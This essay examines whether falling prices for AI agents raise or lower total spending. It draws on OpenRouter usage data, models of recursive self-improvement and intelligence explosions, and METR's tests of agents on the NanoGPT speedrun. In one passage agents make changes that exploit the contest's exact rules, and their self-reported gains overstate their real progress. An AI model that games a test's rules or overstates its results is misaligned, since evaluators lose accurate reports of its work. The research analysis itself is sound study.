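In *A generational infrastructure buildout might hinge on AI agents*, Long (2025) of Goldman Sachs makes a similar argument about the whole market. Long supposed that people sent chatbots as many queries as they send search engines, about 5 trillion a year. At half a cent each, those queries would bring in around $27 billion. If computing costs then fell a thousandfold over ten years, computing for those queries would cost less than $1 billion a year. The number of questions people will type is limited, so cheaper chat means less spending on it. Long argued that agents could change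 this because they might work through far more material in many more steps.

Since then agents have come to generate much of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that weekly use rose from 5.4 trillion tokens at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026, and that agents' share rose from 19% to 79%. Agent use therefore grew roughly 190-fold and all other use about 12-fold. Some of that growth comes from agents rereading their own work dozens or even hundreds of times.

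Agents still fall short on some ordinary office work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Supporters of the elastic view see this as a reason to expect more spending later, because firms have yet to buy the work that agents still get wrong.

### Is demand running out?

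The OpenRouter data also provide some evidence against this view. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid token use grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026 while the average price fell by 83%, so spending rose 7.6-fold. Those figures imply an elasticity of demand of about 2.1, close to the middle row of the table. But OpenRouter's own measure of the elasticity dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose by 39% but spending did not grow.

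Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, concludes that spending is flatlining and that the elasticity is falling "ever closer to zero". Flat spending with 39% more tokens means an elasticity of 1, so the second claim is wrong. If the elasticity were near zero, customers would have bought about the same number of tokens and spent much less. Kedrosky is right that cheaper tokens no longer increase spending at this elasticity.

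Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, reaches the same conclusion for the whole industry. The paper argues that token volumes and prices are moving at roughly the same speed, so cheaper inference alone does not raise revenue. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated short-run elasticities just above 1 and saw "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects".

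Supporters of the elastic view can answer that these are short-run measurements. A firm may need a year to reorganise its work around cheap agents, and four weeks of data from one marketplace would capture little of that change. This is a fair reply, but it also weakens the spring elasticity estimate of 5.5. New customers arrived and models improved during 2026 while prices fell, so that estimate probably reflected much more than price.

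A sale in the summer of 2026 comes closer to an experiment. On July 30 OpenAI cut the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, but didn't change the price of Sol, the most powerful version, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenRouter customers already had a temporary 50% discount on Luna and Terra, so for most of the sale they paid 90% less than the old list price for Luna and 60% less for Terra. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, but only by about a tenth for Sol.

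At those prices, spending rose about 1.4-fold on Luna and 2.2-fold on Terra, which implies elasticities of roughly 1.1 and 1.9. The response was probably weaker for the market as a whole, because about three quarters of the market share that the two models gained came from OpenAI's competitors, and a customer who moves a job from an expensive model to Luna may spend less in total. But average daily use of Luna and Terra was 38% higher in the six days after the temporary discount ended than during it. Some large customers had evidently found lasting uses for the cheaper models, though they still benefited from OpenAI's lower list prices.

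### Buyers who trade down

This kind of switching is a problem for the elastic view if firms use price cuts mainly to save money. Rising bills have pushed companies to curb their use of AI and look for cheaper models, many of them Chinese, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). Gartner advises clients to use small models for simple, frequent tasks and keep the best models for difficult work.

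In 2025, though, many firms upgraded to more capable models as prices fell, according to a *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article quoted by the blogger asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. In January the median token came from a model that scored 0.30 on an index of intelligence, and by the end of the year it came from one that scored 0.44. Firms that keep upgrading see little of Epoch AI's 13-fold price decline, because that figure is for a fixed level of performance. But this evidence predates the price war, and firms with larger bills have more reason to economise.

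### Work that people still have to check

Even a firm with plenty of useful work may be unable to use more output. Someone has to define each task, check the result and put it to use, and the cost of that work does not fall with the price of tokens. Suppose an agent completes an analysis for $5 and a researcher spends $50 worth of time checking it. If the agent becomes 13 times cheaper, the total cost falls only from $55 to about $50.40. With an elasticity of demand of 2, the firm orders 19% more analyses, and its spending on agents falls by 91%.

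Gartner similarly warns that in software, costs can rise faster than productivity and that most organisations cannot yet measure what they get for the money. The problem is smaller where a computer can check the work, as with code that has good tests or a mathematical proof in a formal language. Better agents might also need less checking. If a new model cut the cost of the researcher's time from $50 to $5, the cost of each analysis would fall by more than four-fifths. That is far more than free tokens could save, so greater reliability would raise demand more than any cut in token prices.

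### Spending to keep up with rivals

Competition could make firms spend heavily on agents even if they gain little from it collectively. Suppose two laboratories compete for a lead worth $100 million, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the agent work they buy. In the standard economic model of such a contest, each spends $25 million. With ten laboratories, total spending rises from $50 million to $90 million.

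If agents become 13 times cheaper, each laboratory buys 13 times as much work, spends the same amount and has the same chance of winning. So rivalry can explain high spending, but in this model falling prices do not increase it. Spending would grow only with more competitors or a larger prize. The extra work is not necessarily wasted, because a discovery that fails to win the race may still be useful to customers or other researchers.

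### Where the two views conflict

The elastic view and the apple-picking model give opposite results when the price falls and reach stays the same. In the earlier illustration, where agents can reach half the tree, a 13-fold price cut raises their search rate from 10 to 130, and the best amount to spend on them falls by five-sixths, from 0.22 to 0.037. On a curve with a constant elasticity of 0.5, the same price cut raises spending 13-fold.

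They differ because the apple-picking curve flattens completely once agents have found everything within reach. A simplified version, again an illustration, shows where the effect changes direction. Suppose agents search alone, the discoveries within their reach are worth M in total, and W units of work find M·(1 − e^(−W)) of that value. If a unit of work costs c, the firm keeps buying until the next unit finds only c worth of discoveries:

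M·e^(−W) = c

Its bill is then

c·W = M·W·e^(−W)

which is largest at W = 1. At that point agents have found 63% of the value within reach, and the bill is 37% of M. A price cut raises spending until the firm reaches that point and lowers it afterwards. The elastic view is right about problems on which agents have barely started, and the apple-picking model about those they have already searched thoroughly.

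After a new model lets agents make further progress on a problem, price cuts at first increase spending on it, then reduce it as further improvements become scarce. Total spending keeps rising only if the value of the work agents become able to do grows fast enough to offset the falling cost of the work they could already do.

A seller could test this by cutting the price of one model and tracking how much customers spend on problems they had already given it. If the model had already found most of what it could, spending on those problems would fall. The discounts on Luna and Terra are inconclusive because OpenRouter's customers could also bring new work.

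## The case that automated AI research would drive runaway spending

Falling prices eventually reduce spending on work that agents already do, so total spending can explode only if agents keep becoming much more capable. Some researchers think agents could cause this themselves by speeding up AI research. Better models would also earn more revenue and attract more investment, which companies would spend on computing for more agents and experiments.

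People often call the technical half of this process recursive self-improvement. METR avoids the phrase as a technical term because some people use it whenever AI helps improve AI, while others use it only when the feedback makes growth faster than exponential. The effect on spending depends on how strong the feedback is.

### From Good to the growth models

Economists have since put Good's 1965 argument into equations that allow for ideas becoming harder to find. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions under which automation could make economic growth explosive. They emphasised full automation because the tasks that machines cannot do come to limit growth, however quickly machines do the rest.

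Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in Forethought's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months through better software alone, even with a fixed stock of chips.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. A simple simulation with full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors reached a singularity, a date at which growth would become infinite, within six years. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed models of this kind, expect automated research to speed up an economic transformation but doubt that it would cause one by itself.

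### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when training a model to a given level of capability takes less computing. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell 700-fold.

Each gain in efficiency usually slows later gains directly, because the easiest improvements come first. But it also yields a more capable model from the same amount of computing, and that model can do more of the research, which can speed up later gains. Cunningham and colleagues call this path from efficiency to capability and back to efficiency the core feedback loop.

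Three elasticities describe the process:

- a is the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of discovery.
- b is the effect of efficiency on capability.
- c is the effect of capability on the rate of discovery.

In an invented example, b is 2 and c is 0.3. A 1% gain in efficiency then raises capability by 2%, and each of those percentage points raises the rate of discovery by 0.3%, for a total of 0.6%. The strength of the loop is therefore the product b·c. If agents stopped being any help with research, c would be zero and so would the product, however capable the models became. Adding the direct effect gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

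a + b·c > 1

If a is 0.2, the total is 0.8, and doubling efficiency raises the rate of discovery by 74%. Because the rate less than doubles, efficiency grows more slowly in percentage terms and its next doubling takes 15% longer. If the total is 1.2, the rate of discovery rises by 130% and the next doubling takes 13% less time. If the first doubling took a year and the total stayed at 1.2, efficiency would double infinitely many times in less than eight years.

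Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time needed for each round of AI improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. No real laboratory could achieve this, because training a new model takes time. This minimum training time rules out a singularity, but growth could still be faster than exponential.

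### Money as part of the loop

The condition above assumes a fixed amount of computing. Cunningham and colleagues also model an economic loop, in which capability raises output, the extra output pays for more computing, and more computing raises capability further. Output can be a country's GDP or one company's revenue.

This adds three elasticities. Let y be the effect of capability on revenue, t the effect of training compute and data on capability, and r the effect of experimental and inference compute on the rate of discovery. Progress now sustains its own acceleration if

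b·c/(1 − a) + y·t + y·b·r/(1 − a) > 1

The first term is the core loop, rearranged so that without extra money it has to exceed 1 for progress to speed up. The second is revenue spent on training, and the third is revenue spent on research. In the example, the core loop contributes 0.75. If y is 0.1, t is 2 and r is 0.4, training adds 0.2 and research adds 0.1, for a total of 1.05. Progress would slow down on a fixed budget, but if the company reinvests its revenue, progress and spending both speed up.

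Investors who expect a breakthrough may start this loop early by funding the computing before any customer does. Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investment pays for much of AI companies' spending, even though their revenue has roughly tripled each year. Investors can also stop funding the computing if the revenue takes too long to arrive.

### Faster progress without more spending, and the reverse

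Capability could accelerate without spending accelerating too if agents became much better at improving algorithms but little better at work that customers want. In the formula, y would be close to zero and the core loop would be above 1. Spending could then stay flat, as in the earlier example of a laboratory with a fixed budget. Even if customers wanted the new models, spending might lag capability, because improving software on existing chips can be faster than building data centres.

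Spending has already risen sharply without an obvious acceleration in capability. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found that OpenAI's research computing grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, and that the time horizon of its models, the length of task they complete half the time, grew at nearly the same exponential rate. In their model, steady growth in capability requires steady growth in computing, so a company has to keep multiplying its spending just to maintain the same rate of progress.

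More recent measurements show some acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites METR's estimates that the time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023. These estimates alone cannot show whether agents caused the change, because companies were also hiring and buying chips rapidly.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

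To compare their condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, agents and experiments into a single quantity, research effort. They leave out the economic loop, which they expect to be slower, and write the condition for the core loop as a product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

When progress is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. By one estimate, efficiency and effort each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of about 1.

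They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. Because they define capability as the exponential of the index, the elasticity is about 6.5. The remaining number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a one-point gain, such as that from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, has to make research about 15% more productive.

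Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with Claude Code in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% a point. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough.

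They think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes only human work, which is one part of research. If labour made up a third of research effort, making it four times as productive would raise the total only about 1.6-fold, or 3% for each point. Ho and Whitfill (2025) make a similar adjustment in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Counting computing as about two-thirds of research input cuts their estimate of the returns roughly threefold, to below 1.

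But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anson Ho's estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. That would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so even the 9% average would exceed it. But OpenAI's rapidly growing use of agents suggests that research effort is now growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold. The calibration is therefore only weak evidence that the loop falls short of the threshold, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration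 in the near future.

#### Cheaper agents as a second loop

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues separate efficiency in training models from efficiency in running them. If agents find ways to run models more efficiently, the same chips can run more agents, which can speed up research on training. This loop could push the total above 1 even if the core loop alone did not. It would stop helping if additional agents no longer sped up research, and Cunningham and colleagues take METR's tests on a small language model as a sign that the loop is currently weak.

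Tadepalli gives the cost of running agents a larger role. In his model, progress accelerates on a fixed amount of compute only if the share of research tasks that AI can do and the research output from each unit of inference compute both grow fast enough. If only the share grows, the laboratory spreads the same compute over more tasks. Greater output per unit isn't enough by itself either, because people doing the remaining tasks slow the research.

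He scales both returns so that each must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. His central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varies the inputs within the range of published evidence, 49% of his simulations produce a self-sustaining acceleration. He warns against reading that figure as a probability, because the data are noisy and describe past AI development rather than current work. His model also leaves out experimental compute. Learning how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else would.

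Epoch AI reports a 13-fold annual fall in price. If better algorithms explained all of it, efficiency would be far above the threshold, but cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also reduce prices.

In Tadepalli's equations, doubling the number of chips adds as much agent work as doubling efficiency. If efficiency grew too slowly to sustain the acceleration, a laboratory could therefore sustain it by buying chips ever faster, for as long as it could pay. Runaway spending is most likely when the technical loop is almost strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself and buying more chips makes up the difference. If the loop were much stronger, capability could accelerate on the chips that laboratories already own.

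### How one fixed input caps the agent budget

Two inputs are complements if more of one makes the other more useful, and a shortage of either holds back the result. They are substitutes if more of one can readily replace the other.

Suppose a laboratory repeats a research cycle with two stages of equal length, in which agents develop an idea and then a bank of chips tests it. If the laboratory buys ten times as much agent work, the first stage shrinks to a tenth of its length, but the tests take as long as before. The whole cycle takes 55% of the original time, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even unlimited agent work could only double the speed, because the tests would still take half the original time.

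More thinking could replace tests if agents learn to choose better experiments or run smaller ones. The right-hand column shows the speeds in that case, calculated with a standard formula for substitutes.

| Agent work, with the bank of chips fixed | Research speed if complements | Research speed if substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
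| Unlimited | 2.00 | Unlimited |

Suppose research at the original speed is worth $100 million a year, its value rises in proportion to speed, and a unit of agent work costs $10 million. In the complements column, going from 10 units to 100 costs $900 million and adds $16 million in value. The laboratory profits most by buying about 3.5 units for $35 million. If agents become ten times cheaper, it buys about 13 units and its spending falls to $13 million.

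In the substitutes column, an extra unit is always worth more than $25 million, so at a price of $10 million the laboratory would keep buying until it ran out of money or chips.

The cap in the complements column depends on the number of chips available. If revenue or investment pays for twice as many chips, the best amount of agent work also doubles. Total research spending could then explode even if agent work and experiments are complements, but spending on both would rise together.

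### Do laboratories need more experiments?

Data from AI companies support both columns of the table. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measured how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards computing as it became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. They used 27 yearly observations across the four companies.

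Whitfill and Wu's measure is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of computing to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. The two are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. They first estimated it at 2.58. They then accounted for experiments close to the size of the largest models needing more computing as those models grow, and the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

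An explosion looks possible with a fixed amount of computing power if the higher estimate is right. Under the lower estimate, it would require improvements to become easier to find as algorithms advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, a ratio taken from a report about OpenAI in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year, which points to a very different ratio, though neither figure is conclusive. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but if the ratio changed over time, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

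#### Replies to the experiment bottleneck

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson applies estimates of substitution between labour and capital in other industries to AI. They imply that, with fixed computing power, even unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress by a maximum of between 2 and 100 times. He finds a maximum below 10 implausible, because researchers with abundant help could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the system.

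He also doubts that the estimates apply. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, but automation could change it by many factors of ten. They also reflect the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster.

Better algorithms would let a laboratory run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips. A sceptic can object that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that efficiency gains do not provide more of those. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of computing, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence that other things matter too, but it does not show that laboratories could do without more computing, because their total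 computing grew greatly over the same decade.

Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion at 10–40%, despite the bottlenecks. In such an explosion, less than a year of algorithmic progress, without new hardware, would have the same effect as increasing training compute at least 100,000-fold. He thinks a shortage of compute would probably matter little early on but could stop the process later.

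### Human judgement and coordination

Agents may also need people to choose what to study and recognise promising results. How much this limits progress depends on how many tasks still need people and how easily other work can make up for them. In Tadepalli's model, people move to the tasks that AI cannot do. Under his central assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, unlimited agents would raise research output at most sixfold if they could do half of all research tasks, and about 370-fold if they could do 90%. If no task can make up for another, the limits are twofold and tenfold.

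AI's judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But the comparison starts after someone has framed each decision, so it may leave out part of what a research leader does.

Even agents with excellent judgement could get in each other's way. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. A million AI researchers would likewise need to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work.

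Better tools for coordination, such as Anthropic's agent teams, let a project use more agents at once. Trammell shows that if these tools improve as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual conclusions about an explosion still hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer or is replaced by steady exponential growth. A laboratory would then waste money if it bought agents faster than it learned to coordinate them.

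Agents can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time gain when agents replace people, but still expects a limit on how many can usefully work together at once.

### Chips and financing

The economic loop also needs suppliers who can provide more computing as spending grows. If chip production cannot keep up with demand, prices rise, and spending may rise sharply while the amount of research hardly changes. Local opposition can also slow the construction of data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

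A slowdown in the growth of computing could greatly delay progress in AI agents. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 projections, in which that growth slows after about 2028. They forecast that agents would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the earlier trend continued. For 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. Their model assumes that experimental compute limits algorithmic progress and that extra labour, whether human or AI, cannot replace it, so the forecast is not evidence that this bottleneck will hold.

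Some algorithms may also bring large gains only in very large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found in work that Cunningham and colleagues discuss. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could then discover methods that they lacked the computing power to use. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to huge runs because computing power was growing so quickly, and that they might look for methods that make better use of small runs if it stopped growing.

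### Gains confined to narrow tasks

Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration is more likely to be limited to work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, than to extend across the whole economy. Other work could progress more slowly if it depended on data that better algorithms could not replace.

The economic loop would then be weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. AI companies can increase their revenue quickly while their effect on the economy is small, but they could not keep tripling it for many years unless their customers gained far more from AI than these executives expected.

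Cunningham and colleagues suggest that narrow progress might spread, because a system built to improve benchmark scores could discover how to make models learn from very few examples and keep learning while they work. Such models could learn to do many jobs for which training data are scarce. If progress became self-sustaining, they expect that further investment in computing and data would probably bring high returns, which would attract more money. They have not yet estimated the condition that includes the economic loop, so there is no comparable figure for how close AI companies are to runaway growth in both capability and spending.

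## How quickly the returns on agent spending have fallen in tests

Each of these arguments depends on how soon another dollar spent on agents yields less than a dollar of value. Few tests have measured this at budgets large enough to hire a skilled person. In one such test, published in July 2026, METR gave agents up to $10,000 each to work on a single research problem and compared their progress with what people achieve for the same money.

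The problem comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants all use the same eight chips and must reach the same accuracy in predicting web text, but they may change the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. Some of their ideas have spread beyond the contest, including Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training, which the developers of the much larger Kimi K2 adopted.

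### What a 1% improvement costs in human work

METR asked two prolific entrants about six of their records. They recalled spending 142 hours on changes that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. This gave 10 hours per 1%, but the model's estimates for the six records were about 37% too low, so METR scaled the figure up to 16 hours. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

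The estimate could be much too low. It leaves out around 500 hours that one entrant spent during the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that time would add 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. The estimate also omits the work behind published research that some entrants borrowed. An original idea took roughly eight times as much work per 1% as a borrowed one. Computing costs are also missing, but they were only about $3,000 for those 18 records.

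The cost of each 1% improvement hardly changed as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR found this surprising because improvements usually become harder to find. METR could therefore draw human progress as a straight line, with every further $2,500 buying another 1% improvement.

### What the agents achieved for $10,000

METR started six models from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 chips for up to five days, and the software prompted it to continue if it tried to finish early. In most runs, the bulk of the money went on experiments.

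The agents' own scores overstated their progress. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the fastest will keep some that were fast just by luck. METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 hadn't made training any faster. Opus 4.8 had made it about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, as much as the speedup from one or two human records.

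METR finds a model's expenditure horizon by plotting its gain against its spending and locating the budget where the model's flattening curve meets the straight line for people. The model makes more progress than people for the same money only below that budget. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300, and the two models that achieved nothing had horizons of zero. METR estimates that all human work on the contest cost about $250,000, so the longest horizon is little more than 1% of that.

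Because the human cost is uncertain, METR also calculated the horizons assuming human costs of $1,000 and $10,000 for each 1% gain. The table adds the agent's gain at each horizon, which is the horizon divided by the human cost.

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
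| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Opus 4.8's horizon varies 120-fold across the table, so it is a poor guide to the agent's worth in dollars. The gains show more clearly how quickly returns fell. GPT-5.5 had gained 0.16% after spending $160 and 0.92% after $2,300, an elasticity of about two-thirds. Quadrupling its total spending from there added only 0.02 percentage points, an elasticity of about 0.02. Opus 4.8's returns fell in a similar way, although its last horizon lies beyond the $10,000 limit and assumes that the agent would have found almost nothing more. Each curve comes from a single run, so these elasticities are rough.

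METR thinks more efficient software could make the runs much cheaper without lengthening the horizons much. Once a curve flattens, the horizon is the agent's total gain multiplied by what it costs humans to gain 1%. An agent that achieved the same 1.5% gain for a tenth of the money would have almost the same horizon.

### The horizon and the money saved

However, the cheaper agent would save its owner more. Suppose people charge $2,500 for each 1%, and an agent finds 1% in its first $500 of spending and nothing afterwards. Its horizon is $2,500, because that is what it costs for people to match it. A sensible firm would stop the agent at $500 and save $2,000.

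Now suppose the agent finds 0.6% for $500 but needs another $2,000 to find a further 0.4%. Its horizon is still $2,500. People could find that 0.4% for $1,000, so the firm should again stop using the agent at $500, but this time it saves only $1,000. METR considers the saving a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value, but finds the horizon easier to estimate.

A positive horizon exists only if agents are ahead of people at small budgets and fall behind at larger ones. If an agent's curve never drops to the human line, people don't become the better buy at any budget. METR would then describe the agent as it describes people, by the price of each further 1%.

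### Which changes were worth keeping

Some of the agents' changes made training faster only by exploiting the contest's exact rules. One change stopped training as soon as a check showed the target accuracy. For METR, the contest's maintainer reviewed ten changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and would have accepted seven. Those seven produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. If only those changes counted, Opus 4.8's horizon would be closer to $2,000.

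The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data best but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Such work can still be valuable. METR classified the contest's first 77 records and found that shallow and moderate ideas accounted for a 21-fold speedup, and deeper ideas for a further factor of about 1.5. By 2026, though, people had already made many of the easy changes, and at least one earlier record came from an agent.

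Test results can also be distorted when agents already know earlier human work. METR first tried starting agents from a record set in 2024, but the models evidently remembered later records. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one. METR did not count those runs as evidence, because the agents would have seemed to discover quickly what they already knew.

### Fresh problems and a missing horizon

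Earlier tests had also found that agents did better than experts on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR cites two such tests, RE-Bench (Wijk and colleagues, 2024) and PaperBench (2025). RE-Bench consisted of seven machine-learning engineering problems, and its cost figures excluded the computing for experiments.

Newer agents do not always fall behind. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested 20 models on eight new research tasks, including choosing training data and fine-tuning existing models. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, the same for every participant, ran the experiments on one chip, with a limit of 40 hours' computing. Twenty-four experts worked under the same limits, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt set the standard.

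Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. But its final results were only 14% better. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against spending, Opus 5.5 stayed ahead of the experts at every budget, so its expenditure horizon was not defined.

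The same model might still have a horizon on the speedrun. Opus 4.8, which was tested on both, roughly matched the best experts' final results on the new tasks for about $290 a run. That implies a horizon of around $9,000 on those tasks, even if spending more would not have improved its results. On the speedrun its horizon was $3,300. People had already worked on the speedrun for almost two years, whereas the new tasks had no history of improvements.

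Jaffe and Sherburn also used a model to classify 540 of the solutions that models had submitted. It found no invented methods in those or in the experts' submissions, so at this budget people did well without inventing anything. The tasks also gave every participant a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, that drop could be due to chance.

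#### Paying a model to think for longer

Jaffe and Sherburn tested Opus 5.0 at several levels of reasoning effort. Its efficiency relative to the experts rose from 0.58 at low effort to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the maximum. They then required it to produce 200,000 tokens before it could wait idly for an experiment to finish. This raised its efficiency by another 38% and the total cost by 53%, an elasticity of about 0.76. The 95% interval for the change in efficiency runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain, so the evidence that returns were still high is weak.

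If returns to thinking stay high, laboratories could make better use of scarce chips by buying more tokens. Jaffe and Sherburn added their results to Cunningham and colleagues' model of self-sustaining acceleration. With those results, acceleration in a fully automated laboratory would sustain itself across most of the range of returns that Cunningham and colleagues consider. If people still received a third of research spending, acceleration would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. These calculations assume that agents' judgement improves as quickly on a large laboratory's problems as on tasks for a single chip.

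### Curves that flatten late, or only for a while

Agents often improve in jumps. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) examines progress curves from 13 public sources and finds long flat stretches with rare jumps between them. A test that ends during a flat stretch will make the level at which agents stop improving look lower than it is.

The default time limit can also be too short for the work. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write training tasks for another model. When the time limit rose from 45 minutes to 180, Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, an elasticity of about 0.8. The agent needed the time because it had to try a task on the other model to find out whether the task was too easy or too hard. On the research tasks in *ResearchGym* (2026), by contrast, gains typically stopped after about nine hours. After that, the agents used their computing power for retries, debugging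 and experiments much like earlier ones.

A fast agent may plateau early because it has already done most of what it can. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), OpenAI's Astra solved 49.6% of scientific tasks within ten minutes, against 25.9% for Anthropic's Fable. Between 20 and 60 minutes, Astra gained 2.0 percentage points, while Fable gained 11.8 and overtook it.

Agents may also plan differently when they have more time. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that a machine-learning agent's results rose steadily with its time limit, but that its score at the same point in a run depended on the limit. METR takes its whole curve from one long run, so the early part may understate what an agent could do with a small budget.

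### Could better prompting remove the plateau?

These results may partly reflect poor instructions or tools. In one set of tests, an agent had to learn a hidden judge's taste in poems from a limited number of scores. Its results roughly doubled at every budget when researchers told it that a near-perfect result was possible and, whenever it tried to finish, replaced it with a fresh copy working from its notes. With these changes, the agent used more of its budget and learned more from each score.

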